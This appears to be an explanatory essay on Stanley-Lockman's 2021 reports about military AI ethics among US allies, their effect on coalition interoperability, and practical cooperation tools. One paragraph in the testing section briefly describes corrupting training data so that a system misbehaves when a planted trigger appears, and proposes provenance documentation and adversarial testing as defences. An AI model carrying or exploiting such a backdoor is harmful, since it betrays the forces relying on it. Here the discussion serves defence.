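# Zoe Stanley-Lockman on responsible military AI and allied cooperation

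## Who is Zoe Stanley-Lockman, and why did she think allies' AI ethics would affect how they fight together?

Zoe Stanley-Lockman is a defence analyst who writes about military innovation, new technology and cooperation between armed forces. In August 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, published two of her reports on military artificial intelligence. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) compared how six US allies approached the ethics of AI in defence, and a companion report dealt with practical cooperation. She argued that allies that hold their AI to different standards may find it harder to fight side by side, which makes those standards a matter of military effectiveness as much as conscience.

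She earlier worked on the defence industry, arms exports and military capabilities at the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), which lists her as a former associate analyst but gives no dates. She later worked in Singapore, in the Military Transformations Programme of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS). PRIO's *Zoe Stanley-Lockman*, an undated profile by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, lists her in that post. She joined the institute's project "Warring with Machines" to study how machine learning fits into the economics, management and operations of defence. She was probably at RSIS by July 2019, when the school published Lockman and Raska's *Singapore Defence Technology Summit* (2019), a commentary on the competition for talent and supply chains in AI and 5G. Her co-author, Michael Raska, had encouraged her early that year to take up the ethics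 of military AI. In December 2020 the NATO Defense College published Gilli, Gilli and colleagues' *NATO-Mation* (2020), a study of AI strategy for the alliance that she co-wrote with three others. The CSET report names no employer and gives the views in it as hers alone.

### The American principles

When she wrote, the United States was the only country that had adopted ethical principles for AI in defence. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee advising the Pentagon, began drafting them in July 2018 and took fifteen months. It held public consultations, expert roundtables and a tabletop exercise, and officials from close partner countries took part in some meetings. The Defense Department adopted a slightly altered version in February 2020, under five headings.

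"Responsible" means that staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI. "Equitable" means that the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the people who work with a system understand the technology and how it was developed, which requires auditable methods, data sources and documentation. "Reliable" means that a system has explicit, well-defined uses, and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its service life. "Governable" means that engineers build a system to do its intended job, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to let people disengage or deactivate it if it acts in unintended ways.

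The department had loosened the board's wording in places. It removed the word "harm" and did not specify whether a human or an automated system should do the switching-off. None of the five headings is about law, because the department treated compliance with existing law as the basis for all of them.

By 2021 the work had moved from writing principles to applying them. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which led the department's AI work, had run a pilot training course, and in May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up a senior council to advance the effort across the department under the name "responsible AI". Allies were part of this from the start. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then the JAIC's director, had described the principles as a route to cooperation abroad and to interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to operate together. The JAIC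 had also opened the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum for allies and other partners. NATO adopted its own principles, listing lawfulness first, two months after her report came out.

### Why she left autonomous weapons out

Stanley-Lockman studied software that supports people: mission planning aids, some command and control systems, cyber detection, intelligence tools, and the administrative programs that any large organisation runs. She set aside autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action and were the main subject of public argument about military AI in those years.

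Stanley-Lockman left autonomous weapons out of her analysis. AI and autonomy overlap, but some autonomous systems contain no AI, and AI used for other work, such as ranking officers for promotion or sifting intercepted messages, can also be biased, opaque or wrong. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a large literature had grown up around those talks, while the ethics of the other systems had drawn much less attention. Foreign ministries also tended to lead on weapons, and she wanted to know what defence ministries thought, since they had more say over the software. The Pentagon itself treated the subjects separately, having had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012, so leaving weapons out made the comparison with the American approach more direct.

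Her choice matched what NATO was discussing. Hill, who had recently left the post of NATO legal adviser, wrote in the 2020 essay *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* that autonomous weapons were not at the top of the alliance's agenda. Officials were more interested in surveillance, intelligence and cyber defence, because current technology made those uses likely.

She admitted that the line between these systems and weapons is hard to maintain. Many governments group everything under "military AI", and engineers can build most of the systems on her list into a weapon. Leaving weapons out also weakens her argument somewhat, because allies' rules differ most visibly where force is involved.

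### From ethical gaps to a weaker coalition

If two allies disagree about what requirements an AI system must meet before a soldier may rely on it, each will write its own view into its legal authorisations for fielding the system and into its rules of engagement, which tell troops when and how they may use force. If one ally then decides that the other's system rests on legal, ethical or doctrinal assumptions it does not share, its commanders may find that their forces cannot use that system, or cannot communicate with the troops beside them who do.

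Stanley-Lockman also thought differences over AI ethics could divide governments over who bears the danger. An ally that sets strict ethical limits on the AI it develops may contribute less to a joint operation, and its partners may conclude that it is not taking its share of the risk to life. Later in the report, drawing on a French debate about soldiers and risk, she describes the opposite case, in which a technically advanced ally sends AI-enabled support and fewer troops, and countries with more soldiers on the ground resent it. In both cases, governments become less willing to act together. Because shared values help hold the alliance together, she expected the political damage to affect operations.

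Suppose three fictional allies, Arden, Brevia and Corland, run a joint mission against an armed group. Arden contributes a program that combines drone footage with intercepted phone traffic and flags vehicles likely to be carrying weapons. People decide whether to fire. Arden's rules let a commander order a strike on a flagged vehicle once an officer has reviewed the evidence. Brevia's lawyers want to see how Arden trained the program before any Brevian officer relies on it, but Arden's supplier refuses to hand over the records. Brevia's rules of engagement therefore forbid its commanders to treat a flag as grounds for a strike. One night the program flags a convoy in Brevia's sector. The Brevian commander has to send up a drone to check, which takes forty minutes, and by then the convoy has gone.

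The next morning, men from that convoy ambush a Corland patrol and kill four soldiers. Corland has nine hundred troops in the country, while Arden has thirty analysts at an airbase. Members of Corland's parliament ask why their soldiers are dying while Arden sends software and Brevia declines to act on it. Corland's government then confines its troops to base, which leaves the coalition much weaker even though the program worked and nobody broke the law.

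The invented case involves two problems that her argument treats as one. Brevia's problem is ethical and legal, and a common standard for documenting training data would largely solve it. Corland resents Arden because Corland's own people are the ones getting shot at, and it would resent this just as much if all three countries had signed the same principles. Agreement on AI ethics would at best give the allies a chance to discuss this beforehand.

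### Is the damage inevitable?

Stanley-Lockman's language is mostly careful. She writes that differences "could" imperil cohesion and that forces "may" be unable to work together, and the summary that CSET posted with the report is similarly cautious. But in one sentence of the introduction she goes much further, writing that if allies do not bring their views on AI ethics into line, the result "will inevitably undermine" mutual understanding and joint work between their forces.

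That sentence is a forecast, and the evidence for it is thin. The notes to the passage cite a general's speech, a think-tank article, a RAND Corporation report on deterrence and a podcast interview, and she describes no coalition that a disagreement over AI ethics had damaged. There was hardly any such experience to draw on in 2021, so it would be unfair to hold the gap against her too heavily.

The most authoritative source is the speech by General Denis Mercier, then NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, who was in charge of preparing the alliance's forces for the future. He gave it on 22 March 2018 at Genval in Belgium, to an informal meeting of the alliance's senior civilian and military bodies. In *SACT's opening remarks to the NAC/MC Away Day*, Mercier (2018) began with how disruptive technologies can change the nature of warfare. Stanley-Lockman quotes him as saying that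 legal, ethical and political differences between allies could "endanger our capacity to operate together". This is good evidence that a senior commander was worried three years before she wrote, but it is little evidence of how likely the trouble was, since Mercier said only that it "could" happen. According to Hill, one outcome of the meeting was the mild suggestion that allies might wish to discuss the legal implications in a forum such as NATO.

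Mercier's successor, General André Lanata, sounded less worried. In the foreword to Gilli and colleagues, he wrote that ethical reflection was essential but must not slow research, and he expected the ethical issues to emerge as the work went on.

The interview Stanley-Lockman cites in her note on "inevitably" is an odder source. In it, Yll Bajraktari, executive director of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, was discussing a ban on autonomous weapons, a subject she had excluded, as she acknowledges in the note. He also made a weaker claim than hers, saying that if allies joined such a ban and the United States stayed out, the split would "likely" hinder interoperability.

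The Convention on Cluster Munitions, in force since August 2010, produced almost exactly the split Bajraktari feared. It forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer weapons that scatter small bomblets over a wide area. All six allies in her study joined it, and the United States did not. The negotiators foresaw the difficulty and wrote Article 21, which lets a member state take part in military operations with a country outside the treaty, even one that might use cluster munitions. The member's own forces still may not use them, or expressly request their use when those forces alone control the choice of munition. The member must also tell its partner about its obligations and do its best to discourage use.

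British, French and German troops kept serving beside Americans in Afghanistan after the cluster munitions treaty took effect. This was an easy test, because American forces are not known to have used cluster munitions in that war after 2002. Additional Protocol I of 1977 is another example. Among many other things, it requires its members to review new weapons for legality. The United States never ratified it, but most of its allies did, and they have fought several wars together since.

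NATO lawyers regard this as normal. Hill cites Peter Olson's 2014 account that the alliance does not require a common body of law and expects each participating state to act lawfully under the law that applies to it. "Inevitably" is therefore too strong, because allies with different duties can fight together if each knows what the other may not do and they plan around it. In the invented case, Brevia could agree in advance to treat Arden's flags as tips and keep a drone in the air to check them. The coalition would hold, although the arrangement would cost money and some convoys would still get away.

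Software is harder to keep separate than a bomb, though, and this difference favours her argument. A gunner knows whether a shell is a cluster munition, but an officer reading an intelligence summary on a shared network may not know that an ally's program produced half of it, or what data went into the program, and so cannot tell whether national rules allow anyone to act on it. Article 21 works only where people can say who used what. A treaty also puts the disagreement in writing, whereas allies' AI strategies, as Hill warned, share much of their vocabulary, and it is unclear whether the states would agree on what the words require of a particular military system. The essay gives the example of data, where there was no agreed transatlantic approach to many of the legal questions about handling it. NATO members had agreed on sharing battlefield evidence to prosecute foreign terrorist fighters,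 but only after much legal dialogue.

This evidence supports the version of her claim in which unexamined differences will slow coalitions down and reduce trust between allies, and will do so more as the allies share more AI output.

Differences between allies can also help. *Shared Responsibility*, a spring 2022 article in The National Interest, argues for variety, at least in research and development, where partners who see a problem differently are more likely to solve it. It is more cautious about operations, where mismatched skills, timetables and laws can badly hurt a coalition. It also notes that coalition members often discover, once fighting begins, that they disagree about policy and strategy. That can be read as a warning, but it also suggests that disagreement is normal in coalitions, with or without AI.

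Stanley-Lockman would accept much of this. She called American leadership on AI ethics a "two-way street" and wanted the Pentagon to learn from allies who had gone straight to practical tools. She says less about how a difficult partner can be useful in the field. If Brevia's lawyers had obtained the records they asked for and found that Arden had trained its program on another country's vehicles, Brevia's stubbornness would have helped the whole coalition.

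## What did she find when she compared six allies?

Stanley-Lockman spends most of her report trying to find out whether real allies disagree as Arden and Brevia did. She gathered what France, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada, the Netherlands and Germany had published on the ethics of military AI and compared it with the American principles. The six agreed on a good deal, and differed mainly over national control of the technology and how far civilian rules for AI should apply to defence.

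She worked from public documents and sorted the countries by how much they had published. France and Australia had "articulated" views, the UK and Canada "emerging" ones, and the Netherlands and Germany "nascent" ones. She calls this scale subjective and flexible. Very little of the material was official policy. The Australian text reported on a workshop, the Canadian one was a research paper on enhancing soldiers' abilities, the British one was an introductory guide from a government laboratory, and the German one came from a company and a research institute. Only France had published a military AI strategy, but she drew part of her account of French thinking from an advisory committee.

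### France and "controlled AI"

The French Ministry of Armed Forces published its strategy in September 2019 and organised its guidelines around "controlled AI". The French word, *maîtrise*, is closer to "mastery" and refers to harnessing and governing the technology, not to a human operator's control over a weapon.

During design, the ministry identifies a system's most critical functions. The more critical the function, the higher the standard of safety, security and explainability that developers must meet before the ministry will validate it. The ministry considered errors caused by unrepresentative training data, faulty algorithms, and users who do not understand how the system behaves. It also expected adversaries to tamper with training data and French troops to operate where communications fail, so it wanted systems that stay predictable in new situations.

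Stanley-Lockman found a weakness in this scheme. A system can pass its checks and then behave differently somewhere nobody tested it, or change during its service life. To address this, the ministry called for standards and certification, but it said little about how its existing validation would have to change.

To maintain control, the ministry also wanted to keep track of which algorithms a system uses, how they fit together and what data they learned from, so that engineers could trace a malfunction. The American principle of traceability requires much the same. The French also wanted these records so that France would not depend "on technologies over which it has no control". They complained of a Chinese and American "stranglehold" on AI and listed weapons among the critical applications that France must be able to audit.

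An American supplier that cannot hand over its data, for commercial or legal reasons, could therefore fail the French test however well its product works. Brevia's lawyers made nearly the same demand. As she notes, the requirement mixes ethics with protectionism, and an ally subject to it would struggle to tell which was the motive. The strategy also has few specifics on hardware and cloud computing, which the French themselves did not consider strengths, so it offers only partial independence.

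The French Ministry for the Armed Forces' Defence Ethics Committee, set up in January 2020, had by then issued opinions on augmented soldiers and on autonomy in weapons, and had left decision-support software for later. From these two opinions she drew the idea that relying heavily on a technology is itself irresponsible if troops can no longer fight without it. The ministry's opinion on AI itself, *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies*, came only in 2025.

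She also reports a debate among French officers about risk. In a 1999 statement of doctrine, the French Army held that the state gives a soldier the responsibility to inflict death and destruction "at the risk of his life". Some officers have asked whether that description still fits a person who strikes from a safe distance, and whether it is ethical for two sides to face very unequal risks. She gives the obvious reply that a commander who could protect his own troops and does not is the one behaving badly. Her evidence for the debate is a handful of writings and an interview, none of which represents a ministry position, so it does not establish a French rule. The debate is more about distance from the fighting than about AI, but it explains part of her worry about allies sharing danger.

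### Australia's tools

Australian officials took a different approach. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reports on a three-day workshop in Canberra in mid-2019, attended by 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants posted short claims online about what military AI should or should not do, with evidence for and against. The organisers sorted the results into five "facets", each with a question: who is responsible for AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record what it does. They chose not to draft principles because existing ones varied and could contradict one another. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the report that February to inform possible policy, though the report carries a notice that it is not an official position.

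The organisers produced three tools. The first is a checklist where a developer describes the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, how it will work with its operators and the safeguards against misuse. The developer also names an ethical framework, brings in experts and picks suitable tests. The second is a risk matrix, in effect a spreadsheet with a row for each activity. Each row lists the ethical issue, the risk to the project if nobody deals with it, the planned action, a deadline, a named person and the progress so far. In the sample row, the issue is unjust bias in an algorithm, the risk is "high" and the work is half done.

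The third tool is the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP). Contractors write one for projects above a certain level of ethical risk, setting out how their software will meet the government's legal and ethical requirements. Defence officials can use the plan to spot problems early and to inform the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. Contractors have a commercial reason to take it seriously, since a legal flaw found late can delay or prevent a sale.

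Stanley-Lockman considered this one of the most concrete practices any US ally had developed. That was true on paper, but Devitt and colleagues described all three tools as still under internal review, and the LEAPP was a draft that officials had not yet sent out for comment.

One small Australian company was already using the report as a guide. Its product, Athena AI, identifies people and places on a battlefield that soldiers must not attack, such as hospitals, civilians and troops who have surrendered. The software alerts its user when a classification is less certain, so that the user does not trust it too readily. The developers ran workshops and scenarios on law and ethics, and the system came with a 70-page legal and ethical framework.

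As an example of the errors it is meant to prevent, Devitt and colleagues cite the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, one of several cases in which forces hit medical sites whose locations they had been given.

Suppose a developer fills in the checklist for software that marks what troops must not attack as they choose targets in a town, while people make every other decision. The item on misuse is harder to complete. Fighters in Iraq and Afghanistan have packed ambulances with explosives, and an enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store to fool the software. The opposite error is worse. If dust covers the sign on a clinic's roof, the software may not mark the building, and a tired officer may take the missing mark as permission to fire. The developer enters that in the matrix as a high risk, assigns it to a named engineer, and adds damaged,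 hidden and fake symbols to the tests. Because the software affects targeting, it would probably also need a LEAPP. Lauren Sanders, a specialist in weapons reviews whom Stanley-Lockman cites, would then want to know how sharp the video feed is, whether the system can identify combatants, and whether users can adjust the settings.

Athena AI is the best example Stanley-Lockman had, but it helps soldiers decide what to shoot at, which makes it an awkward fit for a study that left out weapons.

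The tools are better developed than the evidence that they work. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) published a case study on developing trustworthy autonomous systems, *A method for ethical AI in Defence*. In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) applied the method to an imagined command system in which one operator manages several uncrewed vehicles. According to the Defence Science and Technology Group, which published that trial, it exposed gaps in policy, including the need for a framework to settle who is accountable for decisions made by and with AI. This suggests that the questions can find real problems. But Devitt, the lead author of the original report, co-wrote both studies, so neither is an independent test.

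Australia was also the only ally to raise "contestability", the idea that people should have a timely way to challenge an AI system that significantly affects them. The government had included it in its civilian AI principles partly because of "Robodebt", a scheme whose faulty automated system sent welfare recipients inaccurate debt notices. In defence, an officer might challenge software that had ranked her low for promotion. Stanley-Lockman writes that the Australian report recommends applying the principle to the military, and she advises the US government to find out whether joint projects could face formal challenges.

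Her reading is stronger than the text supports. Devitt and colleagues record only that participants wanted Defence to consider how people "could or should" contest the use of AI in military decisions, and to tell the public where military practice would differ from civilian practice. Defence could do both and still decide not to allow such challenges.

### Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Germany

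Britain had promised a defence AI strategy, and its defence ministry had an ethics committee about which little was public. The most useful British document was a "biscuit book" from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a short, non-binding guide with questions for anyone planning an AI project. It warns readers that "anything involving legal matters will take longer than you can possibly imagine".

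In 2017, Canada's defence researchers wrote a framework for spotting ethical problems in human enhancement. The framework is broad enough to cover other technologies. It helps officials notice a risk but offers little on what to do next. Canada's defence department must also follow the government's civilian directive on automated decisions, and it had already run into trouble with the privacy commissioner over using AI to improve workforce diversity.

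The Dutch had sent an officer to the JAIC to work on responsible AI. Their defence AI roadmap was overdue, but they had published a research institute's list of AI risks to national security, including dependence on foreign technology companies.

In Germany, the Foreign Office led on military AI, and the defence ministry played a lesser role. The coalition agreement opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and analysts said it was hard to discuss military AI there without the conversation immediately turning to these weapons. German diplomats concentrated on arms control, including how to stop dangerous technology from spreading. Stanley-Lockman thought the Pentagon could learn from this focus, but it left open how the German forces should develop and use ordinary software.

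Airbus was developing the Future Combat Air System, a joint French, German and Spanish programme for crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It had teamed up with Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, to build ethics into the design. Although no EU rule required it for a weapons programme, their engineers tried out the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a civilian checklist that companies use to examine their own systems. They found most of the questions applicable, and left open whether the list should be adapted for defence.

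They also identified eight uses of AI on the aircraft and judged three of them "relatively uncritical" ethically: cyber security and resilience, operator training, and cutting costs over the system's life. She objected that the Pentagon would count some of these concerns as relevant or even critical, because security and resilience are part of what makes a system reliable. Her objection is sound, because careful engineering elsewhere matters little if an enemy can get into the software that identifies targets.

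In an appendix she goes through the EU's principles one by one. Human oversight, protection against attack and independent audits carry over to defence well enough. Other principles conflict with the purpose of an armed force. The EU wants AI that does not harm living beings or lead to people being deceived, and that lets people know when they are dealing with a machine, while armies use force and try to surprise their enemies. A civilian checklist can therefore help an engineer with documentation and testing, but it is little help in deciding when harm is justified.

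### Shared words

She summed up the comparison in a table. The version here leaves out the Dutch column, which listed risks instead of principles. Her table had no column for Germany. Brackets mark topics that the documents treat as minor or leave implicit.

| Theme | United States | France | Australia | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsible | Responsible | Responsibility | Policy and risk appetite | Accountability and liability |
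| Equitable | Equitable | (Bias, under reliability) | (Part of trust) | Ethics | Equality |
| Traceable | Traceable | (Explainability, records) | Traceability | Explainability | Privacy and safe handling of information |
| Reliable | Reliable | Trustworthy | Trust | Trust; assurance | Reliability and trust |
| Governable | Governable | (Under control) | Governance | Resilience | – |
| Controlled | – | Controlled | (Sovereign capability) | – | – |
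| Lawful | Compliance with law | Compliance with law | Law | Legal | Compliance with law |
| Open to society's views | – | – | (Contestability) | – | Effect on society; consent |

She warns that a blank does not mean a country disagrees, since the governments were at different stages. She concludes that the allies all accept existing law as the starting point, want humans to remain responsible for decisions, look for ethical risks from the design stage, and rely on technical safeguards throughout a system's life. The first two are easy to agree on, because no democracy would announce the opposite. Agreement on the other two means more, since they cost money and an outsider could in principle check whether a ministry had done them.

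Sovereignty was the difference most likely to cause friction with Washington. France was the most vocal about it, but Australians at the Canberra workshop also worried about relying on foreign suppliers and getting caught up in American arms export rules. The allies also differed in how civilian law affected their armed forces. Canada's defence department must follow rules written for the whole government, and some European countries apply the EU's data protection law to their armed forces although they do not have to. American defence ethics developed under less civilian legislation. She thought these differences were few and manageable, and wanted governments to monitor them.

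The table makes the allies look closer than they are. In the Canadian framework, "reliability and trust" concerns how close an enhancement is to being ready for use, which has little to do with the American promise to test a system throughout its life. "Consent" in the Canadian framework concerns whether a soldier may refuse an enhancement, while in the British guide it covers legal limits, policy and the willingness of suppliers to take part. Stanley-Lockman gives the definitions in her appendices, but a reader who looks only at the table will miss these differences. She said she did not aim to parse semantic differences between principles, but some of these are differences of substance.

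Later work found both the same resemblance and the same problem with it. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compared American, British, NATO, Singaporean and several international texts and found important similarities and a few notable differences. But "ethical" in these documents did not appear to refer to any coherent ethical theory. The British principle of human centricity requires officials to assess a system's effects on people, and the defence ministry's guidance extends this to the targets of military action. A 2024 international declaration calls for "human-centric" AI but, as Liivoja points out, does not explain what that means.

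### What public documents leave out

Her three categories measure how much a government publishes, which is a poor guide to how much it does. The Netherlands had a reputation as one of the more advanced European allies on military AI, including its ethics, yet she put it in the bottom group. A ministry that kept its strict internal rules secret would be placed there too. She recognized this problem and described a possible Catch-22 in which allies keep quiet because the subject is controversial, although openness might win them trust.

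Interviews would have helped Stanley-Lockman's comparison. *Not smart enough*, a European Council on Foreign Relations study that she cites, drew on interviews and private conversations as well as official papers to assess Germany, France and the UK. Stanley-Lockman took advice from outside experts and credits several of them in her notes, but she did not base the comparison on what officials told her. The documents can also be interpreted in different ways. Hill had credited France with three ethical principles for military AI, and Stanley-Lockman replied that France does not call them principles and that they have more to do with autonomous weapons.

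Five of her six countries belong to NATO. She left out Japan and South Korea because their governments had issued no public views. That is a fair reason, but the omission weakens a study meant to guide American alliances. A note gives some idea of what she might have found there. Researchers had called for a boycott of a leading South Korean technical university over its work with an arms maker. Japan's science council had encouraged universities to screen out military research, and 46 of 183 institutions began to do so in the first year. Such objections concern whether to work on military technology at all, and would not have fitted easily into her table.

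Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group, says in its undated summary *Charting the way forward* that the real test of such commitments is the behaviour that follows. Stanley-Lockman had a similar worry. She warned military bureaucracies against "ethics washing", or adopting the language of ethics with no intention of acting on it, and against offering ethics as their sole contribution because it is a cheap way to "do" AI. She proposed tying ethical risk assessment to the way armed forces adopt AI. Among her six cases, the LEAPP comes closest to this because a contract can explicitly require one.

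## How did she propose that allies cooperate in practice?

A contract clause like the LEAPP binds one supplier to one ministry. For work between governments, *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) recommended that the US Defense Department start with agreements it had already signed. New agreements can take a long time to negotiate, and joint facilities need money from several governments at once. The department already had testing agreements, procurement memoranda, exchange posts and seats in several multilateral bodies, and Stanley-Lockman thought it had barely begun to use them for AI. They were available immediately, though she did not claim they were the best routes.

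She proposed that allies cooperate by aligning their policies, exchanging staff, testing each other's systems, sharing data and agreeing on standards, as well as by buying equipment together. She gave joint procurement less space than the other methods, partly because most allies were spending less than the United States on digital equipment and the gap in capabilities was growing. Small early projects would let these allies take part anyway, and might build goodwill for harder ones.

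Data was the most awkward problem for allied cooperation. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) had argued that AI takes so much data and so many resources to develop that allies would find it harder to share the burden and operate together. Stanley-Lockman cites the article, and several of her proposals would let allies share less data or start with the least sensitive kind.

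### Renting a test range

The United States had test and evaluation agreements with twelve countries, including all six in her comparison. Under these agreements, a country can test a system at an ally's site and pay for each use of the site. According to Stanley-Lockman, no other type of international agreement offered this option. Governments can also test together, transfer equipment, exchange results and post staff to each other's sites. The standard form allows multiple test periods over several years, which suits software that changes after delivery. She took much of this detail from a 2002 agreement with Canada, so the terms of other agreements may differ.

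Testing abroad is useful because a test result for an AI system holds only for conditions like those of the test. For example, a program trained to spot trucks in desert footage may have learned the shape of a truck, or it may rely partly on the hard shadow beside it. More tests in the same desert cannot show which, because the shadow is always there. Under a cloudy northern sky the shadow disappears, and a program that depended on it will miss trucks. A good score in those conditions is much better evidence that the program recognises the trucks themselves. The Australian air force did something similar with search-and-rescue software, testing whether it could find an orange life raft on a river and on a sea with whitecaps.

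There is also a political benefit, because a government is more likely to trust a result from its own test range than a supplier's claims. In the invented coalition, Brevia could run Arden's program against Brevian vehicles and count the mistakes. It would still lack the training records, but its lawyers would have some evidence of their own. That evidence would be limited, because one more range adds only one more set of conditions.

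Ordinary tests can also miss sabotage. If an attacker corrupts the training data, the program may behave normally until an input contains the trigger the attacker planted. Stanley-Lockman suggested setting up working groups under the agreements to document where data and models came from and test systems with images designed to fool them. Allies could also pool their results to learn which attacks and failures were most common.

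The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed that the allies build joint test beds. Stanley-Lockman thought these might be the best technical solution, but expected problems with budgets and coordination. Allies could rent test sites until governments built the joint ones, and renting would also help countries that could not afford their own.

She cites the Pentagon's Foreign Comparative Testing programme, which tries out allies' equipment, as evidence that such testing is worthwhile. Drawing on a Defense Department budget document from February 2020, she reports that 280 of its projects had led to purchases over 40 years. She does not say how many projects did not lead to purchases or how many involved software, so the figure is weak evidence about AI. She also does not describe any AI system that a country had tested under the agreements she recommends.

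### Sharing less data

The United States also had procurement memoranda with more than two dozen countries. One of their main purposes was to let each side's companies compete for the other's defence contracts. Stanley-Lockman doubted that the memoranda would help much with buying AI, because exemptions still protect national suppliers and France might prefer its own companies anyway. She was more interested in the clauses on joint research and in annexes where two governments list the technical information they may exchange.

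The annexes let governments decide what to share based on how sensitive it is. Two allies could begin by sharing how they write and update software, then share testing techniques, and add classified research once they trust each other more. Her precedent is an American-Israeli annex that she dates to 1970, though she quotes its terms from a 1988 text. It covered "software development methodologies" and allowed research that was not tied to a particular weapon. She concedes that signing an annex does not guarantee that either side will share anything.

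Allies could also use the same memoranda to support research into building AI without moving raw data between countries. One method is federated learning, in which a coordinator sends every ally the same starting model and each ally trains its copy at home on its own footage. Each ally returns only the model's adjusted settings, the numbers that determine how the model turns an image into an answer. The coordinator averages these settings, usually giving more weight to allies with more data, and sends the result out for another round. If Arden has 6,000 images, Brevia 3,000 and Corland 1,000, their settings count for 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the average. Although the footage stays at home, an adversary can sometimes work out part of it from the settings.

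Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. If Brevia encrypts the numbers 3 and 4 and Arden's computer adds the encrypted versions, the result decrypts to 7, and Arden never learns any of the three numbers. Arden could also analyze an encrypted image for Brevia, and only Brevia could read the answer, but this would take far more computing.

Allies can also train a program on synthetic data, which are artificial records with the same structure as real ones. A navy could generate imitation sonar recordings for its partners without revealing what its real sonar can detect. But if the recordings leave out something that matters at sea, the program will not learn it.

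These techniques were immature in 2021 and needed a lot of computing. She reported an estimate that federated learning took ten times as much computing as training on data held in one place, which risked cancelling the savings from working together. She therefore recommended it for narrow projects. The estimate comes from an August 2020 podcast interview with Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET, and she does not say what sort of system it referred to. It is a poor guide to how much computing federated learning needs in 2026. The extra computing depends on how many partners take part, how different their data are and how many rounds of averaging the model needs. Three ministries with their own data centres would need a very different amount from a network of thousands of small devices.

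### NATO, the AI Partnership for Defense and Five Eyes

Stanley-Lockman looked to three forums for cooperation among larger groups. In NATO, she was most interested in standards, because its standardization office was the largest military body of its kind, even after budget cuts. Members already had common standards for image formats and data links. She wanted the office to leave general AI standards to civilian organisations and work on questions that only armed forces face, such as how robust a system must be for a given operation. A standard might require developers to record the lighting in their training images, or specify whether troops may use a decision aid in a city if they tested it in the countryside.

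All thirty NATO members would have to agree on a standard, and Stanley-Lockman warned that applying it at home would be harder. She also wanted allies to reuse data from exercises. In September 2019, about 800 people took part in a NATO maritime exercise in Portugal with dozens of uncrewed systems, and recordings from it could help test later software. She left open whether anyone had stored the data in a usable form.

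The AI Partnership for Defense was looser and had no formally negotiated agreement, so it could include Japan, South Korea, Israel and Singapore, along with Finland and Sweden, which were then outside NATO. The JAIC convened it in September 2020 with 13 countries, and Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore had joined by the third meeting in May 2021. The first two meetings focused on responsible AI, and the third also covered the workforce.

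In her ethics report, Stanley-Lockman hoped that the partnership's members would borrow from each other when they wrote or revised their own rules. Singapore had drawn up preliminary principles for defence AI two months before it joined. But the members had talked more about policy than about exchanging data or technology, and in the *Toolbox* she judged it too early to assess what the partnership could do for research or testing.

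Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, had made more progress. Its members run joint defence research through the Technical Cooperation Program, which sets three-year "strategic challenges". For one of these, engineers combined software from four of the countries into a command system called Allied Impact, meant to let one operator control 17 uncrewed vehicles. They tested it in Australia in November 2018, at an exercise with 450 personnel and more than 100 engineers. The five countries had also shared data for Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage.

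A later challenge on AI had a working group on law and ethics. Stanley-Lockman suggested that the group use exercises like the one in 2018 to test the Australian tools or the Canadian framework. This is one of her better ideas, because an exercise would show whether a tired operator from another country notices the warning on the screen, while an ethics checklist filled in at a desk depends on what its author can imagine. Still, Five Eyes excludes France, Germany and the Netherlands, half of her six allies. Its members already trust each other with intelligence, so their success is limited evidence that other countries could do the same.

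Smaller arrangements could supplement the forums. In June 2019 the JAIC agreed to work with Singapore's defence technology agency on disaster relief, a use of AI that few people object to. She noted that even in this field, software for finding flood victims is hard to keep separate from software for surveillance. The American, British and French air forces exchanged senior officers, who could discuss ideas without going through a formal hierarchy.

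The US Army, Navy and Air Force also had science offices around the world that gave out grants and followed foreign research. The offices had no shared directory of their work, so one could unknowingly repeat another's, and little of what they learned reached the officials who planned strategy. This would be easier to fix than most of what she proposed.

### Where the agreements run out

Stanley-Lockman justified cooperation largely by competition with China, which makes the Indo-Pacific the most important region for her argument. But her advice to start with existing tools works least well there, because most of the agreements she wanted to use were with Europeans. Only Australia and New Zealand in the region had access to the testing arrangements, so Japan, South Korea and India would need new agreements or some other mechanism. She proposed substitutes, including research under Japan's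 procurement memorandum, quality checks under a narrower agreement with South Korea, and exchanges of scientists with India and Taiwan once those arrangements were complete. She accepted that the region might need more formal agreements in the long run.

Data ownership is a problem everywhere, because a government can exchange only data it owns, and most defence contracts leave the rights with the contractor. The existing procurement memoranda commit governments to seek agreement with their industries, but do not oblige companies to agree. Arden's supplier could therefore keep refusing Brevia's lawyers even if the two governments had signed everything on her list. Arden would have to obtain the right to share the records when it bought the program.

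Allies may also withhold test data because the data show where their systems fail, even though this is what makes the data valuable. She suggested that governments decide in advance which parts of testing they were most willing to exchange data on. This would let them start sharing, though they would probably share the least embarrassing results first.

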